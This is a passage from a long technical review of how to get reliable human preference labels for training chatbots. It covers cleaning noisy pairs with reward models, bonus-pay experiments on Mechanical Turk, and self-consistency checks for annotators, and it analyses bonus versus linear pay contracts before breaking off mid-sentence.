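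The GPT-4o comparison hides this because it counts ties as successes. By that measure, 45 of the 52 combinations scored at least 50 percent. Flipping the disputed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF scored 55 percent, even though it halved the average reward.

How well the best cleaning method works also depends on the data. Yeh and Li tested it with four other base models. It raised the average reward for all five models on Anthropic's dialogues and on PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of the ten tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It also raised the reward on all four datasets when used with robust DPO. Without cleaning, robust DPO scored below plain DPO on all four, so its corrected loss was a poor substitute for removing bad pairs.

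Flipping did worse than removal partly because many disputed pairs have no good label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the committee had disputed in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The prompt filter's results also suggest that prompts matter. The filter doesn't use the labels, but the 6,000 prompts it selected from Anthropic's dialogues gave a better result than all 160,800 pairs. Cleaning therefore helps partly by removing bad prompts, which more careful annotators could not have fixed.

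The benchmark can't show how many of the removed pairs were mislabeled, because nobody knows the correct labels. Reward models also both clean the data and do part of the judging, and they may favor the same kinds of responses. A committee of them will tend to remove the choices of people with unusual tastes, and Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may delete minority viewpoints.

### When better collection is worth the money

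Developers should usually try cleaning first because it is cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that checking all of Anthropic's pairs with GPT-4o costs about $350, and the committee needs less than six hours on four high-end graphics processors. New human labels for the same pairs would cost about $209,000 at the $1.30 per pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimate.

But a model can only correct a label if it can already identify the better answer. Public reward models can catch an obvious mistake in a chat about dog food. They are much less useful for specialist questions or for the tastes of a particular group, which are the main reasons to pay people for labels. Cleaning also can't recover the judgment a careless annotator would have made with more care. It can delete the guess or replace it with a model's prediction, which on close pairs is little better than another guess.

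A small set of very careful labels may be the cheapest improvement, given how much Kong and colleagues achieved with 50 trusted pairs. Whether to pay more for every label depends on how many errors the money would prevent. Under Im and Li's formula for random errors, halving the noise rate from 20 to 10 percent cuts the pairs needed by 44 percent. A developer paying $1.30 a pair could then spend about $1 more on each and break even. Halving the rate from 5 to 2.5 percent would justify only about 15 cents more per pair.

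## What bonus pay did in experiments with online workers

Paying more for a label makes sense only if it gets people to judge more carefully. Researchers were testing how pay affects online work well before companies needed people to compare chatbot answers. Most of the experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a requester posts a short task at a fixed price, then accepts or rejects the submitted work and can add a bonus. Workers whose work is rejected don't get paid, and their approval rating, which serves as a reputation score, goes down.

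Bonuses improved the work in some early studies and had no effect in others. The size of the bonus and whether more effort could have improved the work explain much of this apparent conflict.

### Higher rates and tiny bonuses

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid people between one and ten cents per task to put shuffled traffic-camera photos back in order. The photos were taken two seconds apart, which made the task hard when traffic was slow, as Watts explained in a talk covered by The Pennsylvania Gazette. People who were paid more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate.

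It is unclear whether this result is evidence about bonuses. According to the Gazette, workers could earn extra for accuracy, and the offer made no measurable difference. But *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes the pay as a fixed sum for each completed task. If this is right, the result isn't surprising, because someone on a fixed rate earns most by doing barely acceptable work and moving on. The Gazette may have misunderstood the word "bonus", which on Mechanical Turk can mean any payment above the posted price.

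Mason and Watts also asked workers what the task should have paid. Workers always named somewhat more than they had been paid, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. So workers paid ten cents felt slightly underpaid, just as those paid one cent did, and had no more reason to try hard. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first number people see shapes their idea of what is fair.

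Shaw, Horton and Chen tested bonuses in 2011 by comparing 14 financial, social and mixed schemes. Four of them tied pay to the quality of the work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that these four put only three cents at stake, on top of a base of 30. Only one of the four, a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, beat ordinary pay. Yin and colleagues count two successful schemes among the 14, both of which made pay depend on other workers' answers. The second was a version of the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks people to predict what their peers will say. With so many schemes in one experiment, one or two could stand out by luck.

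Yin and colleagues paid workers one cent per task and offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. Workers did two tasks in a row. In one experiment they had to click on a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and in the other they had to find all five differences between two pictures. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect on quality or on the time people spent. But even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and there was no group without a bonus, so these experiments can't show whether bonuses work.

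Changing the bonus between the two tasks did have an effect. When it rose from four to 32 cents, people improved by 0.3 more differences than those who stayed at four. When it fell from 32 to four, they lost 0.76 of a difference compared with those who stayed at 32. The cut had a larger effect than the raise, which should interest any company that lowers its rates partway through a project. Yin and colleagues left out the roughly one-fifth of workers who couldn't say correctly how the bonus had changed, so the average effect on all workers was probably smaller.

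### Bonuses for proofreading

Ho and colleagues ran the most informative experiments. In the first, a proofreading task, 1,000 workers searched an article of 500 to 700 words for 20 typos that the researchers had inserted. The researchers offered everyone 50 cents. After accepting, some workers learned that they would get another dollar if they found at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Some learned that they would get the extra dollar regardless, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

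The conditional and unconditional bonuses each led people to find 1.3 more typos on average. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half the workers earned it. It raised the average cost of a proofread article from 50 to 97 cents, while the unconditional bonus raised it to $1.50.

The evidence for these two effects is modest. The p-values were 0.042 and 0.036 after correction for multiple comparisons, but they came from one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. A second experiment with new workers did give almost the same estimate for the conditional bonus, 1.2 typos.

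Ho and colleagues also told half the workers in the first experiment that they would be paid as long as they found a single typo. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5, so the fear of rejection had apparently helped about as much as a one-dollar bonus. Among workers offered the conditional bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference. A company that already removes annotators for bad work may therefore gain less from adding a bonus than these experiments suggest.

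In the second experiment, the researchers varied the size of the bonus and the target for earning it. A five-cent bonus didn't help. For bonuses between zero and one dollar, each extra dollar was associated with workers finding 1.4 more typos, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar. Small bonuses can even hurt performance. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a very small bonus than for none.

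The exact target mattered less, except when it was a fixed number. Workers did better than the control group when they had to find 25 or 75 percent of the typos that others found, although the evidence for the 25 percent target was weak (p = 0.082). Asking for 100 percent brought no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up. The fixed target was five typos. Since the article had 20, this was practically the same as 25 percent, yet workers with the fixed target found 1.9 fewer typos than those with the 25 percent target, which implies that they did slightly worse than people with no bonus. Workers who know the exact minimum may do no more than that, although the researchers found no sign that these workers had stopped reading earlier.

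### When trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues then tried three other tasks. They suspected that bonuses work only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better with more effort. Effort is hard to observe, so they measured the time each worker spent instead and checked whether slower workers in the control group did better.

| Task | Workers | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of offering a $1 bonus |
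|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos | 1,000 in the first experiment | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Saying whether two images are identical, 20 pairs | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than any other pay scheme tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No clear link | No clear difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear link | No clear difference |

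The two failures probably have different causes. Workers without a bonus already got 95 percent of the handwritten words right, so there was little left to improve. On the harder of the two handwritten passages, accuracy was 92.3 percent without a bonus and 93.5 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The speech task had plenty of room for improvement, since workers without a bonus got only 75 percent of the words right. But offering people a dollar may not help them make out words in an unfamiliar accent.

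Four tasks are not many, and time is a rough measure of effort. Conscientious people may be both slower and better at the work, so making everyone else slow down might not help as much as the correlation suggests. Still, the pattern fits older research cited by Ho and colleagues. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers and found that performance pay helped in laboratory tasks where more effort produces better results.

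These tasks are also hard to identify in advance. In *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a later survey of crowdsourcing research, a member of the team admits that their guesses were often wrong.

The image experiment, run on Mechanical Turk, also tested whether people work harder out of gratitude. An earlier study on oDesk had found that workers hired at $3 an hour did better work if the employer then raised their pay to $4 than if they were offered $4 from the start. On Mechanical Turk, an unexpected extra dollar worked no better than one announced in advance. The oDesk jobs lasted three hours and the Mechanical Turk tasks about nine minutes. Preference annotators often work on one project for weeks, so the oDesk result may apply better to them.

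### How large a bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A worker picks the quality of work $q$ that gives the highest value of

$$U(q) = p\,P_{\text{base}}(q) + b\,P_{\text{bonus}}(q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus, and $c(q)$ is what the effort costs the worker. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting the base pay and the bonus. Standard economic models treat the base pay as certain. Here it is uncertain, which is why a higher base can improve quality (there is more to lose) and a guarantee can reduce it.

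If the only choice is between careful and careless work, careful work pays when

$$p\,\Delta P_{\text{base}} + b\,\Delta P_{\text{bonus}} > \Delta c$$

where each Δ is the difference that care makes. Suppose an annotator expects to get the base pay either way, and judging a batch of pairs carefully costs them 60 cents' worth of extra time. If careful annotators pass the bonus test 90 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent, any bonus above $1.20 makes care worthwhile. If the test is so easy that careless annotators pass 80 percent of the time, the bonus has to exceed $6. A poor test is therefore expensive even if it costs nothing to run.

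The effect of a bonus also depends on the worker. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a study by Yin and Chen in which bonuses improved the work of moderately engaged workers but did little for the most and least engaged. On that evidence, a company would do better to remove its least engaged annotators than to offer them bonuses.

### Does effort improve a preference label?

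No published trial appears to have randomly offered some preference annotators a bonus and others none. The closest is *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which compared two kinds of check question rather than two kinds of pay.

We therefore have to use the older tasks to reason about how bonuses might affect preference labels. A bonus worked best when workers compared two images. Comparing two chatbot answers is superficially similar, but it may have no correct answer, whereas anyone who looked long enough could tell whether the images were identical.

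Different preference pairs probably resemble different tasks in these experiments. When one answer is obviously better, most annotators get it right anyway, as workers did with the handwriting. A medical question may be more like the accented speech, because rereading won't supply knowledge the annotator lacks. A pair of long answers is most like the proofreading task when one answer contains a mistake that an ordinary reader can find. The audits of preference data found clear mistakes in roughly 5 percent of pairs.

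Annotators have no view on some pairs, such as the greetings in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues. A bonus might change these labels without improving them, since an annotator could earn a bonus for consistency by always picking the longer greeting.

A developer could check whether a bonus is likely to help by running the pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend, which involves paying a few workers a fixed rate and plotting the time they spend against the quality of their work. To measure quality on preference pairs, the pilot would have to use pairs for which experts had already established the better answer. If slower annotators did no better on those pairs, a bonus would probably be wasted. The pilot couldn't measure quality on near-ties or matters of taste, where no such reference exists.

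The gain in label quality would also have to be large. If a bonus nearly doubled the price of a label, as it did for proofreading, it would have to cut the noise rate from 20 to about 8 percent under Im and Li's formula for random errors. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on more labels at the old price. A smaller bonus, or one that fewer people earned, would be justified by a smaller reduction in noise.

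### How companies pay and check annotators

Pay per item gives annotators a reason to hurry. At 50 cents for a task that takes five minutes, a careful worker earns $6 an hour and someone who rushes and finishes in half the time earns $12. A five-cent bonus for careful work raises the careful worker's wage only to $6.60, while a one-dollar bonus raises it to $18. This may be another reason the small bonuses failed. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that some commercial vendors use it. But workers paid by the hour have no financial reason to think hard either, unless somebody checks their work.

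OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75 percent. This was a demanding standard, since the annotators it hired agreed with one another on only 73 percent of pairs. The result also depends heavily on chance. On a test of 50 pairs, an applicant with a true agreement rate of 73 percent would pass a little over a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would fail about one time in five.

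Liu and colleagues say that current practice relies mainly on monitoring by experts. Coyne describes two main options, checking agreement with the designers' own labels and checking agreement among annotators. He finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none. A company can also drop annotators who give too many unexpected answers. The proofreading results suggest that the threat of being dropped makes people more careful. With preference data, it also leads annotators with unusual tastes to hide them.

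Deliberate cheating seems to be less common than many requesters fear, or at least it was when these experiments were run. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* describes an experiment in which 175 workers rolled a die in private, where nobody could check the result, and earned 25 cents for each point they reported. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5, and the actual average was 3.91. When another 232 workers each reported 30 rolls, the average was 3.57, and only three people had implausibly high totals.

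The same survey describes a cheap way to protect quality, which is to avoid telling workers that their labels will be thrown away. Workers who labelled medical images did worse when researchers told them this. Telling them that the labels would help medical research led them to do more work, but did not make the work more accurate.

Ho and colleagues showed the article as an image so that workers couldn't paste it into a spellchecker, but a current chatbot can read the image and list the typos. A preference annotator can likewise paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. In the model above, this gives the worker a third option, which takes almost no effort and produces much better work than guessing. It is unclear how often annotators do this. A bonus could make it more common, because it rewards passing the test regardless of how the annotator does it.

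When annotators use a chatbot to choose their labels, the company overpays even if the labels are accurate, because a human label costs roughly a hundred times as much as a synthetic one. The labels would also lack whatever the company wanted from people. Easy test questions won't catch these annotators, since chatbots and people nearly always agree when one response is clearly better.

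## Checking annotators: expert review or repeated questions

A company can reward careful work only if it can recognise it, and many preference pairs have no answer key. The usual solution is to have an expert judge a sample of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues argue that this takes too many checks when people's tastes differ. They propose self-consistency monitoring, which means showing annotators some of their own pairs a second time and counting how often the two labels match. This needs far fewer checks if careless annotators guess at random and careful ones rarely change their minds, but both conditions are doubtful.

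### Carelessness as a coin flip

In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η, called the commitment level, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of careful people would prefer answer A, the annotator picks A with probability

$$P(A) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

On a pair that everyone would judge alike, the annotator is wrong with probability (1 − η)/2. If 20 percent of labels on such pairs are wrong, η = 0.6. When 70 percent of careful people would prefer A and 30 percent would prefer B, neither label is wrong, but the coin flips move the labels closer to an even split. With η = 0.6, only 62 percent of labels favour A.

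The model assumes that η is the same for every pair, but Liu and colleagues say most of their results would still hold if annotators took less care over difficult pairs. The assumption that careless labels are random matters more. They justify it by saying that unmonitored annotators will save effort by labelling at random.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a follow-up from largely the same team, adds a second model of carelessness. This model multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1, so a half-attentive annotator still notices large differences. If two answers differ by 3 points, a careful annotator picks the better one 95 percent of the time. Halving the difference lowers this to 82 percent, while flipping a coin on half the pairs lowers it to 73 percent. For a difference of 1 point, both models give about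 62 percent. The second model seems closer to how people skim, but the analysis of repeated questions uses the coin-flip model.

### Matching an expert

Let $a$ be the probability that the annotator picks A, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. They match if both pick A or both pick B:

$$P(\text{match}) = a\,p_e + (1-a)(1-p_e) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

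From the model, $a - \tfrac12 = \eta(p-\tfrac12)$. Substituting this gives

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1+c\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

For a whole dataset, $c$ is the average over all pairs. It is close to 1 when the pairs are clear and the expert shares the annotators' views. It is close to 0 when either the annotators or the expert are evenly split, and negative when the expert tends to prefer the opposite option from the annotators.

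With c = 0.3, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 65 percent of the time, only 15 points above the 50 percent for one who always guesses. A c this low is realistic. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63 percent of pairs, which implies cη = 0.26. If the crowdworkers judged 87 percent of pairs carefully, c was 0.3.

### Matching oneself

For the self-consistency check, the company picks some of an annotator's pairs at random and shows them again. If the annotator guesses, the two labels match half the time. If the annotator is careful, they differ with a small probability δ, because people sometimes honestly change their minds. Liu and colleagues give the match probability as

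$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

This formula has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of $c$, but it contains a slip. Adding the careful and careless cases gives η(1 − δ) + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + (1 − 2δ)η)/2. The published formula is right only if δ is the share of careful judgements that become a coin flip the second time, since half of those would still match. The slip hardly matters when δ is 0.02, but it matters when people change their minds often.

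The formula is also correct only if an annotator who is careful with a pair the first time is careful the second time too. If annotators decide separately each time whether to be careful, someone with η = 0.8 is careful both times on only 64 percent of pairs. The company would estimate η at about 0.64.

### How many checks each method needs

Suppose a company wants to tell an annotator with η = 0.8 from one with η = 1, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. Let $p_0$ be the match rate of the less careful annotator and $p_1$ that of the fully careful one. The normal approximation gives the number of checks as

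$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

With an expert and c = 0.3, the match rates are 62 and 65 percent, and the company needs about 2,800 checks. With repeated questions and δ = 0.02, the published formula gives match rates of 89 and 99 percent, so about 50 checks are enough. The corrected formula gives about 60 checks.

The gap between the two match rates is proportional to $c$, or to its counterpart for repeated questions, and the number of checks depends on the square of that gap. Match rates near 100 percent also vary less by chance. The table uses the corrected formula, and its expert rows assume that the expert's views are split the same way as the annotators'.

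| Check | Match rate at η = 1 (%) | Match rate at η = 0.8 (%) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split careful people 77 to 23 | 65 | 62 | 2,800 |
| Expert, pairs that split them 90 to 10 | 82 | 76 | 440 |
| Expert, pairs that split them 99 to 1 | 98 | 88 | 60 |
| Repeat, careful people change 2% of answers | 98 | 88 | 60 |
| Repeat, they change 10% | 90 | 82 | 200 |
| Repeat, they change 20% | 80 | 74 | 530 |
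| Repeat, they change 32% | 68 | 64 | 1,900 |

So repeating questions has no advantage over expert review when the pairs are clear enough. A company could check annotators on pairs with obvious answers, which is the idea behind golden questions.

If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week at $1.30 a label, 60 repeats add 6 percent to the cost, or about $78. The 2,800 expert checks would cover everything the annotator labels in nearly three weeks. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts for this could have them label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

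Some good annotators will fail even the cheaper test. With a 5 percent error rate, about a quarter of fully careful annotators would fail at least one of six weekly tests.

### Estimates from real preference data

Liu and colleagues also calculate how many expert checks four real datasets would need. They use a lower limit that applies to any test based on one label per pair:

$$P(\text{fail a careful annotator}) + P(\text{pass a careless one}) \ge \tfrac12 e^{-nD}$$

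Here $n$ is the number of checks, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels the two annotators would produce. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, they find it takes 100 to 500 checks to bring this limit down to what they call a reasonable level. Skywork, a curated selection of public preference data, needs far fewer.

These figures are well below 2,800 partly because the limit assumes a perfect checker, who knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each answer. On pairs that split people 77 to 23, the two annotators match the majority's choice 72 and 77 percent of the time, and about 680 checks are enough if the checker knows that choice. The formula for the limit would allow a combined error of 10 percent after only about 200 checks. Real experts know less than the perfect checker, so a company should expect to need more checks than these estimates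 suggest.

Skywork needs fewer checks because most of its pairs have a clear winner. On a pair that everyone would judge alike, a fully careful annotator is never wrong, so one wrong label shows that an annotator sometimes guesses. Someone with η = 0.8 gets one such pair in ten wrong and has less than a 5 percent chance of getting 29 in a row right. In the other three datasets, people would split almost evenly on most pairs, so a single label is weak evidence of whether the annotator was careful.

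Liu and colleagues made these calculations without human experts. They estimated people's preferences using public reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and the average of human ratings on five qualities for HelpSteer. To fit the reward models' predictions to the labels in the data, they sorted pairs into 30 groups by predicted probability and replaced each prediction with the share of labels in its group that favoured the first answer.

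This adjustment may make the data look more ambiguous than they are. A group can be near 50 percent because people are divided, because the reward model predicts poorly, or because the original annotators guessed. Only divided opinion makes an expert's job harder. The results for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have a similar weakness, because nearly everyone might prefer an answer even if its rating is only slightly higher.

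To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues simulated repeated questions 10,000 times for each type of error. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the simulated check had lower error than the theoretical limit for expert review, which doesn't cover tests that use two labels for the same pair. But they generated the matches from the published formula, which assumes random guessing and a known δ, so the simulation can't show whether real annotators behave that way.

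### When careful people change their minds

The main analysis sets δ at 0.02, and the largest value in the sensitivity tests is 0.20. Because of the error in the formula, even at 0.20 a fully careful annotator gives the same answer 90 percent of the time.

In the small retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. If these annotators were always careful, a company would need about 1,900 repeats to tell η = 0.8 from η = 1, which is hardly better than using an expert with c = 0.3. If δ was instead 0.02, they judged only 37 or 38 percent of the pairs carefully and guessed on the rest. That seems unlikely for people who were comparing answers to their own questions.

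Part of the problem is that this study let people rate two answers as about equal and counted a tie on the second viewing as a mismatch. But even a larger study without ties would not separate carelessness from changes of mind, because the match rate depends on both. A company has to estimate δ another way, for instance by retesting annotators it has good reason to trust.

Liu and colleagues claim that the performance of their check doesn't depend on how divided people are over a pair. That is true if careful people hold different but fixed views, but individuals may also waver. Suppose each careful person, asked repeatedly, would pick A 77 percent of the time and B 23 percent. Two answers from the same person would then match 65 percent of the time, as often as answers from two different people, and the company would again need 2,800 checks. Repeating questions is only worthwhile if people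 disagree with themselves much less than with others.

A company can reduce the problem by repeating only pairs on which the annotator reported a strong preference. In the retest, annotators kept 74 percent of their strong preferences, which would lower the number of checks to about 950.

### Consistent without being careful

Annotators can also give the same label twice without judging the pair. They might always pick the longer answer, remember what they clicked the first time, or ask a chatbot. The model excludes all three because it treats each careless label as an independent coin flip.

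The lazy rule is the most damaging. Suppose an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and picks the longer answer on the rest. Those always match, so the overall match rate is

$$\eta(1-\delta) + (1-\eta) = 1 - \delta\eta$$

If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator scores 98 percent, while one who always picks the longer response without reading either scores 100. The test then ranks the two in the wrong order, and a company that based pay on it would pay the careless annotator more. The careless annotator's labels are also worse than random ones, because their errors all favour longer responses and don't cancel out.

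In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several annotators who had compared answers to coding prompts said they sometimes skimmed especially long answers and relied on heuristics to choose. They described the work as exhausting, so these shortcuts weren't necessarily due to laziness.

Memory is probably a smaller problem. When Wu secretly swapped annotators' choices, 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four swaps, even though they had chosen only a moment before. Few people are likely to remember a guess among a thousand pairs several days later. But 40 percent of Wu's annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and anyone whose pay depends on matching their earlier answers could keep notes. A longer gap between viewings makes a guess harder to remember, but it also gives careful people more time to change their minds. Liu and colleagues consider memory only in careful annotators,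 for whom perfect recall is the ideal case, δ = 0.

A chatbot is likely to pass a repeated-question test easily. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the contributions of 50 research papers twice, and the model's two rounds agreed more closely than the people's did. According to the paper, however, a model can be highly consistent because it repeats the same bias.

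In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers used a language model to write summaries. Using one to choose between two answers saves less work, since there is nothing to write, but chatbots have since become much better and easier to get.

A model can influence annotators' labels even when they don't hand over the whole job to it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. An annotator who consults the same chatbot both times a question appears will probably be drawn to the same label.

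Liu and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. In the appendix, they come closest when they remark that careless work is easier to detect if it follows a fixed pattern. But that remark is about expert review, where the checker can compare the labels with the content of the answers. A self-consistency check counts only matches between an annotator's labels on repeated questions, so a fixed pattern helps the annotator pass.

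### Closing some of the gaps

Some lazy rules are easy to catch. If the company swaps the two answers when it shows a pair again, an annotator who always picks the one on the left will contradict their first choice every time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order when it repeated pairs in a study of how similar chatbot answers are. Swapping doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer answer, but the company can count how often each annotator does this. A very high share is a reason to look more closely, although some people prefer detail.

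*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether an annotator's choices are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. No pair appears twice, so remembering earlier answers is less help in passing the check. But it is weaker than repeated questions at catching guessing, because random answers to the three pairs are consistent three times out of four. It also fails to catch a preference for length, since ranking answers by length is consistent. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on annotators.

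Other researchers already use repeated answers to decide how much each person's labels should count. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked people to choose suitable actions for a robot in the same 20 scenarios twice, and gave more weight to those whose choices were stable. This protects people with unusual but settled preferences, who would score poorly if compared with the majority. But it also gives full weight to anyone who consistently follows a lazy rule.

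None of these checks would reliably catch an annotator who uses a chatbot, because a chatbot can rank answers consistently and ignore their position. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) instead uses a form of peer prediction to measure what an annotator's labels add beyond what a language model could supply.

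## Bonus or proportional pay: what contract theory shows

A company that can check its annotators' work can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes (a binary contract) or pay in proportion to the share of checks that match (a linear contract). Liu and colleagues prove that linear pay approaches the ideal faster as the number of checks grows. But the losses in their comparison are small, and a bonus is more robust when the company doesn't know how much effort careful work takes from its annotators.

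### The annotator's choice and the company's

The comparison uses the principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party hires another and can't see how hard the other works. The company first announces a pay rule. The annotator then chooses a commitment level η, the share of pairs to judge carefully. The company can't see η, only the results of $n$ checks, each of which matches with probability $(1+c\eta)/2$, as derived in the previous section. Here $c$ is 0.98 in the main setting for repeated questions and can be as low as 0.3 for expert review.

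If the wage is $w$, the two sides' utilities are

$$U_{\text{annotator}} = G(w) - E(\eta), \qquad U_{\text{company}} = \mu(\eta) - w$$

$G$ is how much the annotator values money, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. $E$ is the burden of effort on the annotator, which rises faster as η approaches 1. μ is the value of the labels to the company, which rises with η but levels off.

The pay rule has to satisfy two constraints. Under the participation constraint, the annotator's expected utility must be at least $U_0$, the utility they would get by turning the job down. Under the incentive constraint, the annotator chooses whichever η gives them the highest expected utility under the rule. If the company could see η, it could ignore the incentive constraint and pay a fixed wage for an agreed level of care. The company's loss from not seeing η is the difference between its utility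 in that case and its utility under a contract that must satisfy both constraints.

In their main simulation, Liu and colleagues set $G(w) = 1-e^{-w}$, $E(\eta) = 0.18\eta^2$, $\mu(\eta) = \tfrac12\eta^{4/5}$ and $U_0 = 0$. The ideal contract then has $\eta$ of about 0.94 and a wage of about 0.17, and gives the company a utility of about 0.30. The units are arbitrary and don't correspond to dollars.

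### Why luck costs the company money

The gap arises because annotators dislike risk. Suppose the company wants η = 0.8. The effort lowers the annotator's utility by 0.18 × 0.64, or 0.115, and a guaranteed wage of 0.122 makes up for it. If the wage depends on a coin flip between nothing and a prize, the prize must be 0.262 to leave the annotator equally well off. The average wage is then 0.131, so the company pays 7 percent more for the same work.

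Any rule that ties pay to a sample of checks adds some of this luck, because a careful annotator can have a bad week. The extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of the wage, so to compare contracts we need to know how fast that variance falls as the company adds checks.

A risk-neutral annotator, for whom $G(w) = w$, cares only about average pay, so luck costs the company nothing. Let the wage be $\alpha + \beta\bar X$, where $\bar X$ is the share of checks that match. Average pay is then

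$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{1+c\eta}{2}$$

Raising η a little increases average pay at a rate of $\beta c/2$ and increases the cost of effort at a rate of $E'(\eta)$. The annotator stops where the two are equal. To get a target level η*, the company sets

$$\beta = \frac{2E'(\eta^*)}{c}$$

With the effort cost above, $E'(\eta) = 0.36\eta$, which is 0.288 at η* = 0.8. The slope β is therefore 0.59 for $c$ = 0.98 and 1.92 for $c$ = 0.3. The weaker check needs a steeper slope because extra care raises its match rate less.

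The company then chooses α so that average pay just covers the effort and $U_0$. Even with a single check, it pays no more than in the ideal case, so the gap is zero. But α is negative (−0.41 for $c$ = 0.98 and −1.08 for $c$ = 0.3), so an annotator whose checks all failed would owe the company money.

### How fast each contract approaches the ideal

For a risk-averse annotator, the results depend on the Fisher information of a check, which measures how much one check reveals about a small change in η:

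$$I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

Liu and colleagues prove that, once $n$ is large, the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \text{ for a binary contract}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \text{ for a linear contract}$$

The linear rate follows from the pay slope. The share of matches has variance $(1-c^2\eta^2)/4n$. Multiplying this by $\beta^2$ gives the variance of the wage:

$$\frac{4E'(\eta)^2}{c^2}\cdot\frac{1-c^2\eta^2}{4n} = \frac{E'(\eta)^2}{I\,n}$$

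Risk aversion changes the slope somewhat but not the rate.

No contract has a faster rate. Pay can reward extra care only through the checks, which contain limited information about η. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, the variance of a wage must be at least the square of the rate at which its average rises with η, divided by $In$. A more complicated pay rule might still beat linear pay by a constant factor.

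To halve the gap, a company that makes 100 checks must increase them to 200 with linear pay and to about 320 with a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 divides the gap by 100 with linear pay and by only 14 with a bonus.

These rates don't show how large the gap is. In the linear simulation it was about 0.0123/$n$. With 100 repeated questions, that is 0.00012, or 0.04 percent of the company's ideal utility of 0.30. With the same settings, a bonus for matching on at least 92 of the 100 repeats leaves a gap of about 0.0008, or 0.3 percent. The gap is nearly seven times as large with the bonus, but few companies would notice either loss. With expert checks at $c$ = 0.3, the gap under linear pay is almost 3 percent, so in this example the quality of the check matters more than the choice between a bonus and linear pay.

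### Why annotators settle just above the pass mark

The bonus has a slower rate because the annotator responds to the test. With many checks, the chance of passing rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow band of η around the pass mark. A little more care greatly improves the annotator's chance of a bonus inside the band, but adds almost nothing well above it.

An annotator who starts well above the pass mark can therefore ease off with almost no risk of losing the bonus. They keep easing off until taking slightly less care would lose them as much in expected bonus as it saves in effort, which happens just above the pass mark. If the company adds checks, the band narrows and the annotator moves closer still. The company can raise the pass mark to keep η where it wants it, but the annotator's safety margin remains thin. Some careful annotators will fail by bad luck, and the company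 has to pay annotators for bearing that risk.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* works this out for checks that give a normally distributed score. Suppose one check has a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is worth as much to the annotator as the marginal cost of effort. The distance between the annotator's quality and the pass mark is then

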